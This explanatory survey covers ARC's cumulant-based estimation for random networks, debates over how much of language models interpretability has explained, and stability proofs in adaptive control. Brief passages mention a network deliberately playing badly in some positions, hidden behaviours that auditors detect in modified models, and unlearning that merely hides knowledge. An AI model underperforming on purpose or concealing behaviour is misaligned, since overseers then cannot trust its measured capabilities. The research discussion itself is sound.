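ARC's clearest success so far is its method for wide networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* studies networks made of plain layers of neurons, with inputs drawn from a bell curve.

Instead of running single inputs, the method passes an approximate description of all the inputs through the network at once. The description consists of *cumulants*, which are summary statistics of different orders. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances (how strongly two quantities vary together). Third and higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve, and are zero if it doesn't. The calculation has four steps:

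1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known. Each input has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are zero.
2. Calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums that enter the next layer. This step is exact for every cumulant the method tracks. For example, if two activations have variance 1 and covariance 0.5, their sum has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.
3. Calculate what the activation function does to them. If a sum follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, then max(0, z) has average 0.40 and variance 0.34. In general, the method approximates the function by a short sum of polynomials, which introduces an error.
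4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and report the averages at the output.

The method suits wide random networks because each neuron adds up many weakly related activations. Such sums nearly follow a bell curve, so low-order cumulants describe their distribution almost completely. With n neurons per layer and cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Achieving this rate required a correction for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, because those terms don't shrink as the network gets wider. When ARC left out the correction, the error stopped falling with width.

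For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε², the fastest version takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. ARC proved this for polynomial activation functions and tested the method on networks that use max(0, z). With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that included fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not tried to optimise the code.

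The advantage is greatest for rare events. ARC changed the last step of a four-layer network so that it outputs 1 only when a sum exceeds 3, and estimated how often this happens. The same amount of computation would allow about 5,700 sampling runs, too few to give a useful estimate for events rarer than 1 in 5,700. The cumulant method had a typical error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer, or about 1 in 570,000. It remained better than every alternative tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

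### Trained networks

All these networks were untrained, so they had not learned anything that needed explaining. ARC expects the method to fail on trained networks because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method discards these. ARC proposes keeping a record of which ones to keep track of and updating it at every training step. ARC compares the present result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the rule for updating the record as the missing inductive step.

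In 2025 ARC reported a partial method for partly trained networks, which have one very wide hidden layer and only their output weights trained. The method's explanation stores tables of numbers that summarise the trained part, but ARC had not yet found an efficient way to add up their effects. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's earlier work with more complicated models, reports that methods using a model's internals beat plain sampling on those models too.

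As of mid-2026, ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding learned structure and using it in an estimate, according to one of its researchers. He considers continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag". In a later online exchange with ARC, one reader wrote that a private program had already calculated the accuracy of M(16,10), the 432-parameter AlgZoo network, from its weights. But the result matches a sampled estimate to all six decimal places. The program probably used the same samples, since a calculation from the weights would be unlikely to reproduce the estimate's random error.

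### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, returned to lead it in August 2026. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, says that its plan depends mainly on two bets:

| Claim | Christiano's odds |
|---|---|
| All computational phenomena have good explanations | "very likely" (no figure) |
| Explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it | less than 50-50 |
| ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete | about 10% |

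The ambitious goals in the last row go beyond the two bets. ARC would have to find explanations automatically, apply them to models trained on real-world data, and use them to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. Christiano thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

He supports the first bet with the record of mathematics and physics. A simulation of billiard balls may show an unexpected bias towards one side of the table, or a search method may succeed 99% of the time when a rough analysis predicted 1%. In essentially every such case, he says, people have eventually understood the result well enough to predict it. He thinks neural networks are more complex than these systems but not different in kind.

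This record is less reassuring than it looks, because researchers tend to choose problems they have some hope of solving. Gowers also restricts his claim to natural statements, and nobody would call a list of trained weights natural. ARC replaces naturalness with a count of bits. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and should each occur 1% of the time. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten should occur by luck, and only a much larger number would need an explanation.

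The second bet is riskier because an explanation that nobody can find is useless. Christiano points out that mathematicians have discovered thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour, so he hopes it can find the explanations too. But people usually discover a mathematical pattern by thinking about the objects involved, which already gives them part of the explanation. Gradient descent only has to lower the loss, so it could find something useful without giving a similar clue to why it works.

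Cryptography provides a more specific objection. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique would scramble a program so that nobody could feasibly distinguish the result from a scrambled version of any other program with the same length and behaviour. A scrambled network would have an explanation, the original program, but nobody could recover it from the weights. ARC therefore plans to watch all of training and record structure as it forms. This plan also changes the problem that Adolfi and colleagues proved hard, in which the searcher receives only the finished network. But ARC hasn't yet shown that the approach works for any fully trained network.

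### What such an explanation would be like

ARC's length limit would allow an explanation of a model with a trillion parameters to contain a trillion numbers. An algorithm could use these numbers to calculate how the model behaves on average, but they would be no easier to read than the weights.

ARC accepts this because people may be unable to understand the parts of a network that matter most for safety, so a method shouldn't depend on people understanding them. For a chess-playing network, the explanation should make it possible to estimate how often the network wins from a given position with less computation than playing the games, but it would not teach anyone chess. If the network played badly on purpose in some positions, the estimate would be lower there, but the explanation would not identify the losses as deliberate. People would have to know which questions to ask, and they would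 have to trust the method on the rarest events, where they couldn't feasibly run the network enough times to check the answer.

Some facts may have no explanation. In an answer published by Edge, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five, and that this is true but impossible to prove. The digits of large powers look random, and powers of five are so sparse that a match would be very unlikely. Such a fact could hold for no reason without contradicting the no-coincidence principle, because it is what one would expect by chance.

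ARC handles brute facts inside a network in a similar way. Suppose the circuit with 100 input bits depends on only ten of them, and happens to output 1 in 502 of the 1,024 possible cases. This is the 49% from before, and it could easily be due to chance. The explanation would be only that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator would then run the 1,024 cases and count, which takes about a tenth as many runs as the 10,000 samples. With time for only 512 runs, it would do just slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling in general, not that it can beat it.

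This answer doesn't work when a lucky result has been deliberately selected. If a training procedure tries a huge number of random settings and keeps the one with the most unusual average output, that output may be far too unusual to attribute to chance, even though no structure in the weights accounts for it. ARC would let the explanation state that the network is an extreme case, and the estimator would have to use this claim without being able to check it. The claim would be true and would improve the estimate, but it comes from the network's training history rather than its workings.

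## How much of a large language model has been explained?

Researchers can explain only a small part of what a large language model does. They can describe what most neurons in some models respond to, and for a few narrow tasks they have found small groups of neurons that control the answer. They disagree about whether a complete explanation is a sensible goal.

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. For each token, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it in two steps. First, attention heads add information from earlier tokens. Then a block of neurons takes the updated list as input, and each active neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every possible next token. Llama 3.1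 8B, a small open model that researchers often study, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 neurons in all.

### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

The obvious way to explain a network is to find what activates each neuron, but this explains little if most neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers found such a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier. It responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars, so its activation could mean that the image showed either one.

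The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. For example, a network can store three features with two neurons by representing each feature as a direction in the plane whose axes are the two activations, with the directions 120° apart. A later neuron detects a feature by measuring how far the activations extend in that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, the result is 1 for that feature and cos 120° = −0.5 for the other two, which max(0, z) turns into zero. If two features are active at once, the result for each is only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so sharing works well when features are rarely active together. With thousands of neurons, a great many directions can be almost at right angles to one another and barely interfere.

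Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, one feature could raise the activations of two neurons, while another raises the first neuron's activation and lowers the second's. The first neuron then responds to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders and their errors

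If features are directions rather than neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. The most popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It works in three steps:

1. It takes a list x of the model's activations at one layer.
2. It computes activations f₁, f₂, … for a much larger number of features, almost all of which are zero for any one input.
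3. It rebuilds the original list by adding up one fixed direction d for each active feature:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + error.

Training keeps both the error and the number of active features small. A person or another AI model then reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a label for it. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per token. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested public autoencoders for this model that have eight times as many features, or about 33,000 per layer.

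The error harms the model's predictions more than its size suggests. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones at a single layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features interact requires autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

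The usual score understates how much worse a model performs with an autoencoder in place. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and rises to 10 when a researcher sets one layer's activations to zero. With the autoencoder, the loss is 2.2. The autoencoder has recovered 7.8 of the 8 points, so it scores 97.5%. But reducing a model's loss takes more computing power the lower the loss already is, so the last 0.2 may account for most of the computing power used in training. In replies to Bushnaq, Leo Gao of OpenAI agreed that such scores are misleadingly high. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind broadly agreed, but warned that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into computing power.

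Other faults are harder to measure. A single feature in a small autoencoder may split into several in a larger one, and a general feature may fail to activate in some cases where it applies because a more specific one activates instead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Readable feature labels are therefore weak evidence that the model uses those features.

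### Tracing a single answer

A list of features doesn't show how one feature leads to another. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs to trace these links for one prompt at a time. One example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should complete with "Austin".

The researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce what the blocks of neurons compute instead of rebuilding their activations. For each prompt, they added corrections to make the substitute match the original model, and fixed the attention weights at their values for that prompt. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight. The researchers calculated all these effects, dropped the small ones and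 drew the rest as a graph.

In the Dallas graph, features for Texas lie between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as a step toward the answer.

However, the method leaves a lot out. Without the corrections, the substitute's top prediction matched the original model's only about half the time in one test, so the corrections can hide important steps. Because the method fixes the attention weights, the graph can't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. The researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they said even these showed only a small part of the mechanism. Each graph also explains just one answer, so a graph for Dallas doesn't establish that the model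 handles every other city the same way.

### Training networks to have few connections

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to make networks that are easier to read by training small transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest cases. Each neuron has only a few connections, so a researcher can follow them individually.

One of their tasks was to close a quoted string in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping the loss on that task below a target, replacing each removed part with its average activation over the ordinary training text. The resulting circuits were, on average, about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss.

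In 2022, researchers studied how GPT-2, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit they found contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and it didn't cover the neurons. In the sparse networks, by contrast, half a dozen channels and neurons are enough for a task of roughly similar complexity, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

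Sparsity makes a network worse at predicting text. Making the network larger while keeping it sparse improves the trade-off, but OpenAI's researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and current open models have billions. Neurons picked at random from a sparse network are also much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits, so even these networks are far from fully explained. The method also creates new networks, so it doesn't explain the ones people already use.

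### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues found that they could get small circuits from an ordinary model without an autoencoder. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on grammatical agreement, using sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". The measure m is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. For each neuron, they compared its activation v on this sentence with its activation v′ on a version with a singular subject, and estimated its importance as

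(v − v′) × ∂m/∂v.

The first factor is how much the neuron's activation depends on the change. The second is how much m would change if the activation rose slightly. The researchers calculated it on a simplified copy of the model, in which linear steps replaced the non-linear ones. This gave better results than an older method and needed only one backward pass.

They then kept the highest-ranked neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and ran the original model. The faithfulness of the circuit is

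(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none),

where m_none is the result when every neuron is at its average. With about 200 neurons, faithfulness was close to its ideal value of 1. The researchers also did the reverse, averaging only the neurons in the circuit, and this removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. The neuron circuits were about as small as those built from autoencoder features, and they needed no error term because the neurons are parts of the model itself.

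Arora and colleagues also repeated the test with cities, states and capitals in Llama. They found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations.

The circuit's roughly 200 neurons are less than 0.05% of the total, so this is a very short explanation by the standards of the field. But it covers only the choice between two verb forms in four types of simple sentence. The circuit contains no attention heads, so it doesn't explain how information about the subject reaches the verb. It also identifies which neurons matter without necessarily showing what each one computes. The test is weaker than causal scrubbing because it sets the remaining neurons to their averages.

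### The claim that neural networks are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, was one of the researchers who first presented the evidence for superposition, and he now thinks they misread it.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an MIT Technology Review article, he found that the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape found in both cats and cars. If so, the neuron detects one feature, and it only seemed to detect two because the researchers had described it in terms of the objects in the pictures.

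The other classic example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Researchers thought this stored the feature for later use, but when Cammarata re-examined the circuit, he found that no later neuron reads the feature back out of that combination. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, but he judges 99% to 100% of them to be easily interpretable in the new version, which has the same size and training data. He then trained versions whose sizes differed by a factor of up to 300. If networks combine unrelated features when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have had more neurons that mix such features.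 Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular types of car. This is better evidence than reinterpreting one neuron, because the two hypotheses predict different results. However, it comes from image classifiers, which do something much simpler than writing text.

Cammarata proposes that neurons that still seem to have several functions may result from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron adds related cases to its original one during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the cases it detects are unrelated.

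His main estimate for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It counts *neuron poles*, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata contrasts it with two results from 2023:

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023, a small one-layer model | A rater's score for each neuron, from 0 to 14 | The median neuron scored 0 |
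| OpenAI, 2023 | Interpretable neurons, by its most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026, Qwen3-32B | Jobs of each neuron pole | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood |

Better tools and newer models probably account for part of this improvement, but the rows measure different things. A neuron that is positive for one topic and negative for an unrelated one would count as two clean poles in the 2026 audit, while a rater in 2023 might have called the whole neuron incomprehensible. The result also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron activates strongly for the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations also include other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata says the percentages depend on such choices and on what counts as "one thing", and that readers should treat them as a rough guide.

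### How well the descriptions hold up

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea more directly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. An explanation may therefore be able to concentrate on the strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

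They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Another model used each description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This figure overstates how complete the descriptions are, because random text is easy to rule out. For example, one neuron activates mostly on text about Colorado but occasionally on "tornado", and a description that mentioned only Colorado would still do well.

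A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers disabled a neuron, which made the model worse, and then substituted the predicted activations. Considering only strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore capture some of what the neurons do, but they miss more than a quarter of the effect even when only one neuron is replaced at a time. The errors could add up if many neurons were replaced at once. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

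The finding about weak activations may not extend to larger models in a helpful way. The research group inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, as it reports in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose steeply. Three other families showed the same pattern to a lesser degree:

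| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one per second, reading the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons for a single token would take more than three days. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out an expert that is always active. Including it raises the share of neurons kept in Goodfire's test from about 8% to about 18%. A complete explanation of even one prediction would therefore be very long if it had to list every neuron that contributes, although none of this shows that the descriptions are wrong.

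Another objection to reading neurons is that the same neuron often activates on texts with nothing in common. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron activates both on the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

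Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Its output also keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. The neurons therefore seem to mix unrelated concepts much less than a list of the texts that activate them would suggest. But knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't explain how the model recognised that "John" was needed. Facts also involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change a lot of them to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

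### Why 90% and 0.01% don't contradict each other

Cammarata's essay received both enthusiastic praise and strong criticism. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he also thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely.

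Cammarata's 90% is a share of neuron poles, and a pole counts if someone can say what it mainly does. Hilton's 0.01% is a share of what there is to understand about how the model works. Nobody has an agreed unit for counting that, so the figure is best read as an informed judgement that the share is tiny, not as a measurement. The two figures are compatible, because someone can label what a neuron responds to without explaining what the model does.

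Even for the small networks that combine permutations, two teams correctly described the individual neurons without explaining how the neurons work together. A language model has thousands of times as many neurons, and it also has attention heads, which determine which earlier words the neurons receive information about.

A model with a million neurons has two million poles. If someone correctly described 97% of them in ten words each, the descriptions would come to almost 20 million words, about as many as in 200 novels, and 60,000 poles would still have none. A reader who wanted to know why the model refuses some requests and not others could search the descriptions for relevant neurons, which would help. But the reader would still have to work out which of those neurons affect the decision, how they affect each other and whether something without a description overrides them. Even a complete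 set of descriptions would not explain the model briefly or fully.

Tests that require more than labels support Hilton's side. Gao, who is optimistic about the field, writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of, so they use weaker ones to see any progress. Cammarata doesn't claim to have solved the whole problem. *Media Monitor* reports that he thinks some people have taken his claims too far, and that he considers it an open question how important combinations of neurons are.

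### The dispute over the goal

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think a complete mechanistic explanation is the wrong goal. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind would have to fit in about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if such an explanation existed, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model.

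Hendrycks and Hiscott are almost certainly right that no paragraph could explain an entire language model, because the model has learned an enormous number of separate facts. Its size alone wouldn't establish this, as the modular-addition network shows. Their argument is much weaker against short explanations of particular behaviours, such as the explanation of verb agreement in terms of 200 neurons.

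They also worry about what a summary leaves out. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and these cases are often the dangerous ones. Most of the encouraging numbers are averages, which can hide failures in such cases. For example, deleting weak activations raises the average loss by 2.9%, but the increase could be spread evenly or concentrated in a few rare situations. The attribution graphs failed to satisfy their creators on about three quarters of prompts, which suggests that hard cases are common.

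Hendrycks and Hiscott's third argument is that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months looking for the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model responsible for one task, and the parts they found worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and DeepMind gave them a lower priority in March 2025.

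That was a fair criticism of many results in 2025, but it now looks too strong. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. Most of the methods they tested for removing dangerous knowledge from a model appeared only to hide it, and the neurons helped to show how. These results are useful and don't depend on explaining the whole model.

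Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down instead. In their preferred method, representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that a model often keeps the same general behaviour after entire layers are removed. This suggests that single parts matter less than their organisation, but it doesn't show that the organisation is impossible to understand.

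Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved in a similar direction, though it still studies what happens inside models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues said that over the previous year they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". They now start from problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choose those where their skills give them an advantage, and measure whether their methods help. The change is evidence that an experienced team found the ambitious approach less productive than it had hoped. It doesn't prove that a full explanation is impossible, because it was a decision about how to use researchers' time.

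Gao defends the ambitious goal. He compares most current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives only fragments of information and can mislead. He compares understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future models to differ greatly from current ones, and thinks people who know why a safety method works will be better able to predict when it will fail. The main evidence for his view is that circuits have become much smaller since 2022, while the tests have become somewhat stricter. But the smallest circuits come from networks that researchers trained to be sparse, so they don't show that the same progress is possible for an ordinary model.

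One critic replied that a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Looking up only the relevant part doesn't solve this, because one would still have to show that the rest of the model doesn't change the answer. Models also contain parts that work against each other, and parts that take over when a researcher disables others. The critic also asked how the goal differs from the pragmatic approach if it is only to answer particular questions more reliably. The two sides may agree on most of the research they would fund. They differ mainly over whether to keep a complete explanation as the target.

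Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, offers a more general reason for optimism. Neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. This comparison is a good reason not to assume that interpretability research must fail. An experimenter can repeat any run exactly and change any single weight, which no biologist can do with an animal. But researchers have not yet fully explained even the tiny M(16,10), despite having full access to its weights.

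Potts also concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safe. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he says, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the time when those tests begin to fail.

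## What is understood about adaptive control systems, and what do their proofs cover?

Like neural networks, adaptive controllers set their parameters from data. Mathematicians have proved that many of them keep the systems they control stable. Some of these proofs take only a few lines and hold whatever values the parameters end up with, but they rely on assumptions about the controlled system that real machines often violate.

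### Feedback and the need to adapt

A controller adjusts the input to a system so that a measured quantity stays close to a target. Cruise control, for example, opens a car's throttle when the car slows down and closes it when the car speeds up. Engineers call the controlled system the *plant*, and the strength of the controller's reaction to an error is its *gain*. If the gain is too low, the car slows on hills, and if it is too high, the car repeatedly speeds up and slows down, because the engine takes a moment to respond and each correction arrives late.

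An ordinary controller has fixed gains, which an engineer calculates from a model of the plant. Fixed gains worked badly for the fast aircraft of the 1950s, because moving a control surface has a large effect in dense air and almost none at the edge of the atmosphere. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) reports that fixed gains could have confined such aircraft to a small range of flight conditions, and that autopilots that change their own gains were the field's first application. In an early definition, from 1957, an adaptive controller monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it.

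An adaptive controller learns while it operates the plant, whereas most neural networks finish training before anyone relies on them. A bad parameter value in the controller can therefore cause damage immediately. The controller's actions also determine which data it receives.

There are two standard designs. In *model-reference adaptive control*, the engineer specifies a reference model, such as a simulated aircraft that responds to the stick just as a pilot would like. The real aircraft and the model receive the same commands, and the controller changes its gains to reduce the difference between their responses. A *self-tuning regulator* instead estimates the plant's parameters and repeats three steps:

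1. Update the estimates using the latest input and output, often by least squares.
2. Calculate the control law that would be best if the estimates were correct.
3. Apply the resulting input to the plant.

### The MIT rule

In 1958, engineers proposed a way of adjusting a control parameter θ that became known as the MIT rule. If e is the difference between the plant's output and the reference model's, and a prime denotes a rate of change over time, the rule is

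θ′ = −γe ∂e/∂θ.

This is gradient descent on the squared error, much like the rule that trains neural networks, with γ as the learning rate. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that engineers soon found this method could make a system unstable, especially when the adjustment lags behind the error.

An engineer who tests only small commands can miss this problem, as a simple example shows. Suppose the plant's output y follows y″ + y′ + y = θr, where r is a constant command, and the reference model is the same with θ = 1. Once the model has settled, its output is r, and the rule becomes θ′ = −γre. The plant and the rule together are stable only if γr² is less than 1. With γ = 0.25 and a command of 1, γr² is 0.25, and θ settles at the correct value of 1. With a command of 3, γr² is 2.25, and the output oscillates with growing amplitude.

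Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, lists the rule's unpredictable failures among the problems that the field had to explain and fix before people could have confidence in adaptive control. The rule moves θ in the direction that would reduce the error if θ had always been constant, and does not account for the effect of changing θ. From the 1960s, researchers instead looked for a stability proof first, then chose the adjustment rule that made the proof work.

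### A proof for an unknown plant

Such proofs usually rely on a *Lyapunov function*, a non-negative quantity that never increases as the system runs. An example is the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. Friction only reduces this energy, so we know without calculating the ball's path that it can't climb out.

The simplest interesting plant is

x′ = ax + u,

where x is the distance from the target, u is the controller's input and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, any small error grows exponentially unless the controller acts, as when someone balances a broom on one hand. The control law u = −kx gives x′ = (a − k)x, so any fixed gain k greater than a would bring x to zero. Since nobody knows a, the controller keeps raising the gain as long as there is an error:

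k′ = gx²,

where g is a positive constant that sets the speed of adaptation. The Lyapunov function is

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2g).

It contains the unknown a, but this doesn't matter because only the proof uses V and the controller never calculates it. The value a + 1 is simply one gain that would work. The rate of change of V is

V′ = xx′ + (k − a − 1)k′/g = (a − k)x² + (k − a − 1)x² = −x².

The unknown terms cancel, and V falls at the rate x². Since V never increases, neither x nor k can grow without limit. V also can't go below zero, so the total of x² over all time is finite. Since x can't change arbitrarily fast, it must approach zero. The argument holds for every a and every starting point.

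Now suppose that a = 3, g = 1, and the system starts with x = 1 and k = 0. Dividing x′ by k′ gives dx/dk = (3 − k)/x, and integrating this gives

x² = 1 + 6k − k².

| | Gain k | State x | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Peak, after about 0.6 seconds | 3 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| In the long run | 6.16 | 0 | 2.34 |

The state more than triples before the gain is high enough to bring it down, but V falls throughout. The gain stops rising at 3 + √10, or about 6.16, when x reaches zero. This is more than twice the gain the plant requires.

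If the same system starts with x = 2, the gain settles at 3 + √13, or about 6.61. In general, the final gain is

a + √((a − k(0))² + gx(0)²),

so it depends on the starting point as well as on the plant. A different plant, with a = 1, would also end up with a gain of 6.16 if it started at x = 5.06. Someone who saw only the final gain couldn't work out a from it. Mareels, Van Gils and colleagues (1999), in *Asymptotic Dynamics in Adaptive Gain Control*, note the same dependence on the starting point for a much larger class of plants.

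The proof therefore gives a short and complete answer to one question, whether x goes to zero, without interpreting the learned number. This gives some support to the view that the learning procedure is the best compact description of a learning system. But besides the procedure, the proof needs an equation for the plant and a goal written as a formula, and nobody has either for recognising the animals in a photograph.

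### What the proof assumes

Even in this example, the proof leaves out things an engineer would care about, such as how large x can get. When the gain starts at zero, the peak of x is √(x(0)² + a²/g). With a = 30 instead of 3, x would rise to about 30 before falling. The proof guarantees that x has a limit, but nobody can calculate it in advance without knowing how large a might be.

The proof also assumes that the controller can apply any input it calculates. In the example, this input reaches about 12.5. If the motor can supply no more than 5, no controller can bring the plant back once x exceeds 5/3, because the plant then pushes outwards with a force of 3x, which is more than 5. In the example, x passes 5/3 while the gain is still only 0.31. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe later methods that account for this kind of limit by treating the missing part of the input as a known disturbance.

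Another assumption is that the input acts in a known direction. If the plant were x′ = ax − u, the same controller would give x′ = (a + k)x, and every increase in the gain k would make the system less stable.

The same simple rule works for many larger plants. Ilchmann and Ryan (2003), in *On Gain Adaptation in Adaptive Control*, describe the general result for linear plants, whose equations contain only sums of their variables multiplied by constants. The state goes to zero and the gain settles at a finite value, provided that the plant meets certain conditions. With one input and one output, there are three:

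- The input must push the output in a known direction.
- It must act directly on the output's rate of change, not through further stages.
- If something held the output at zero, the rest of the plant would have to settle down by itself.

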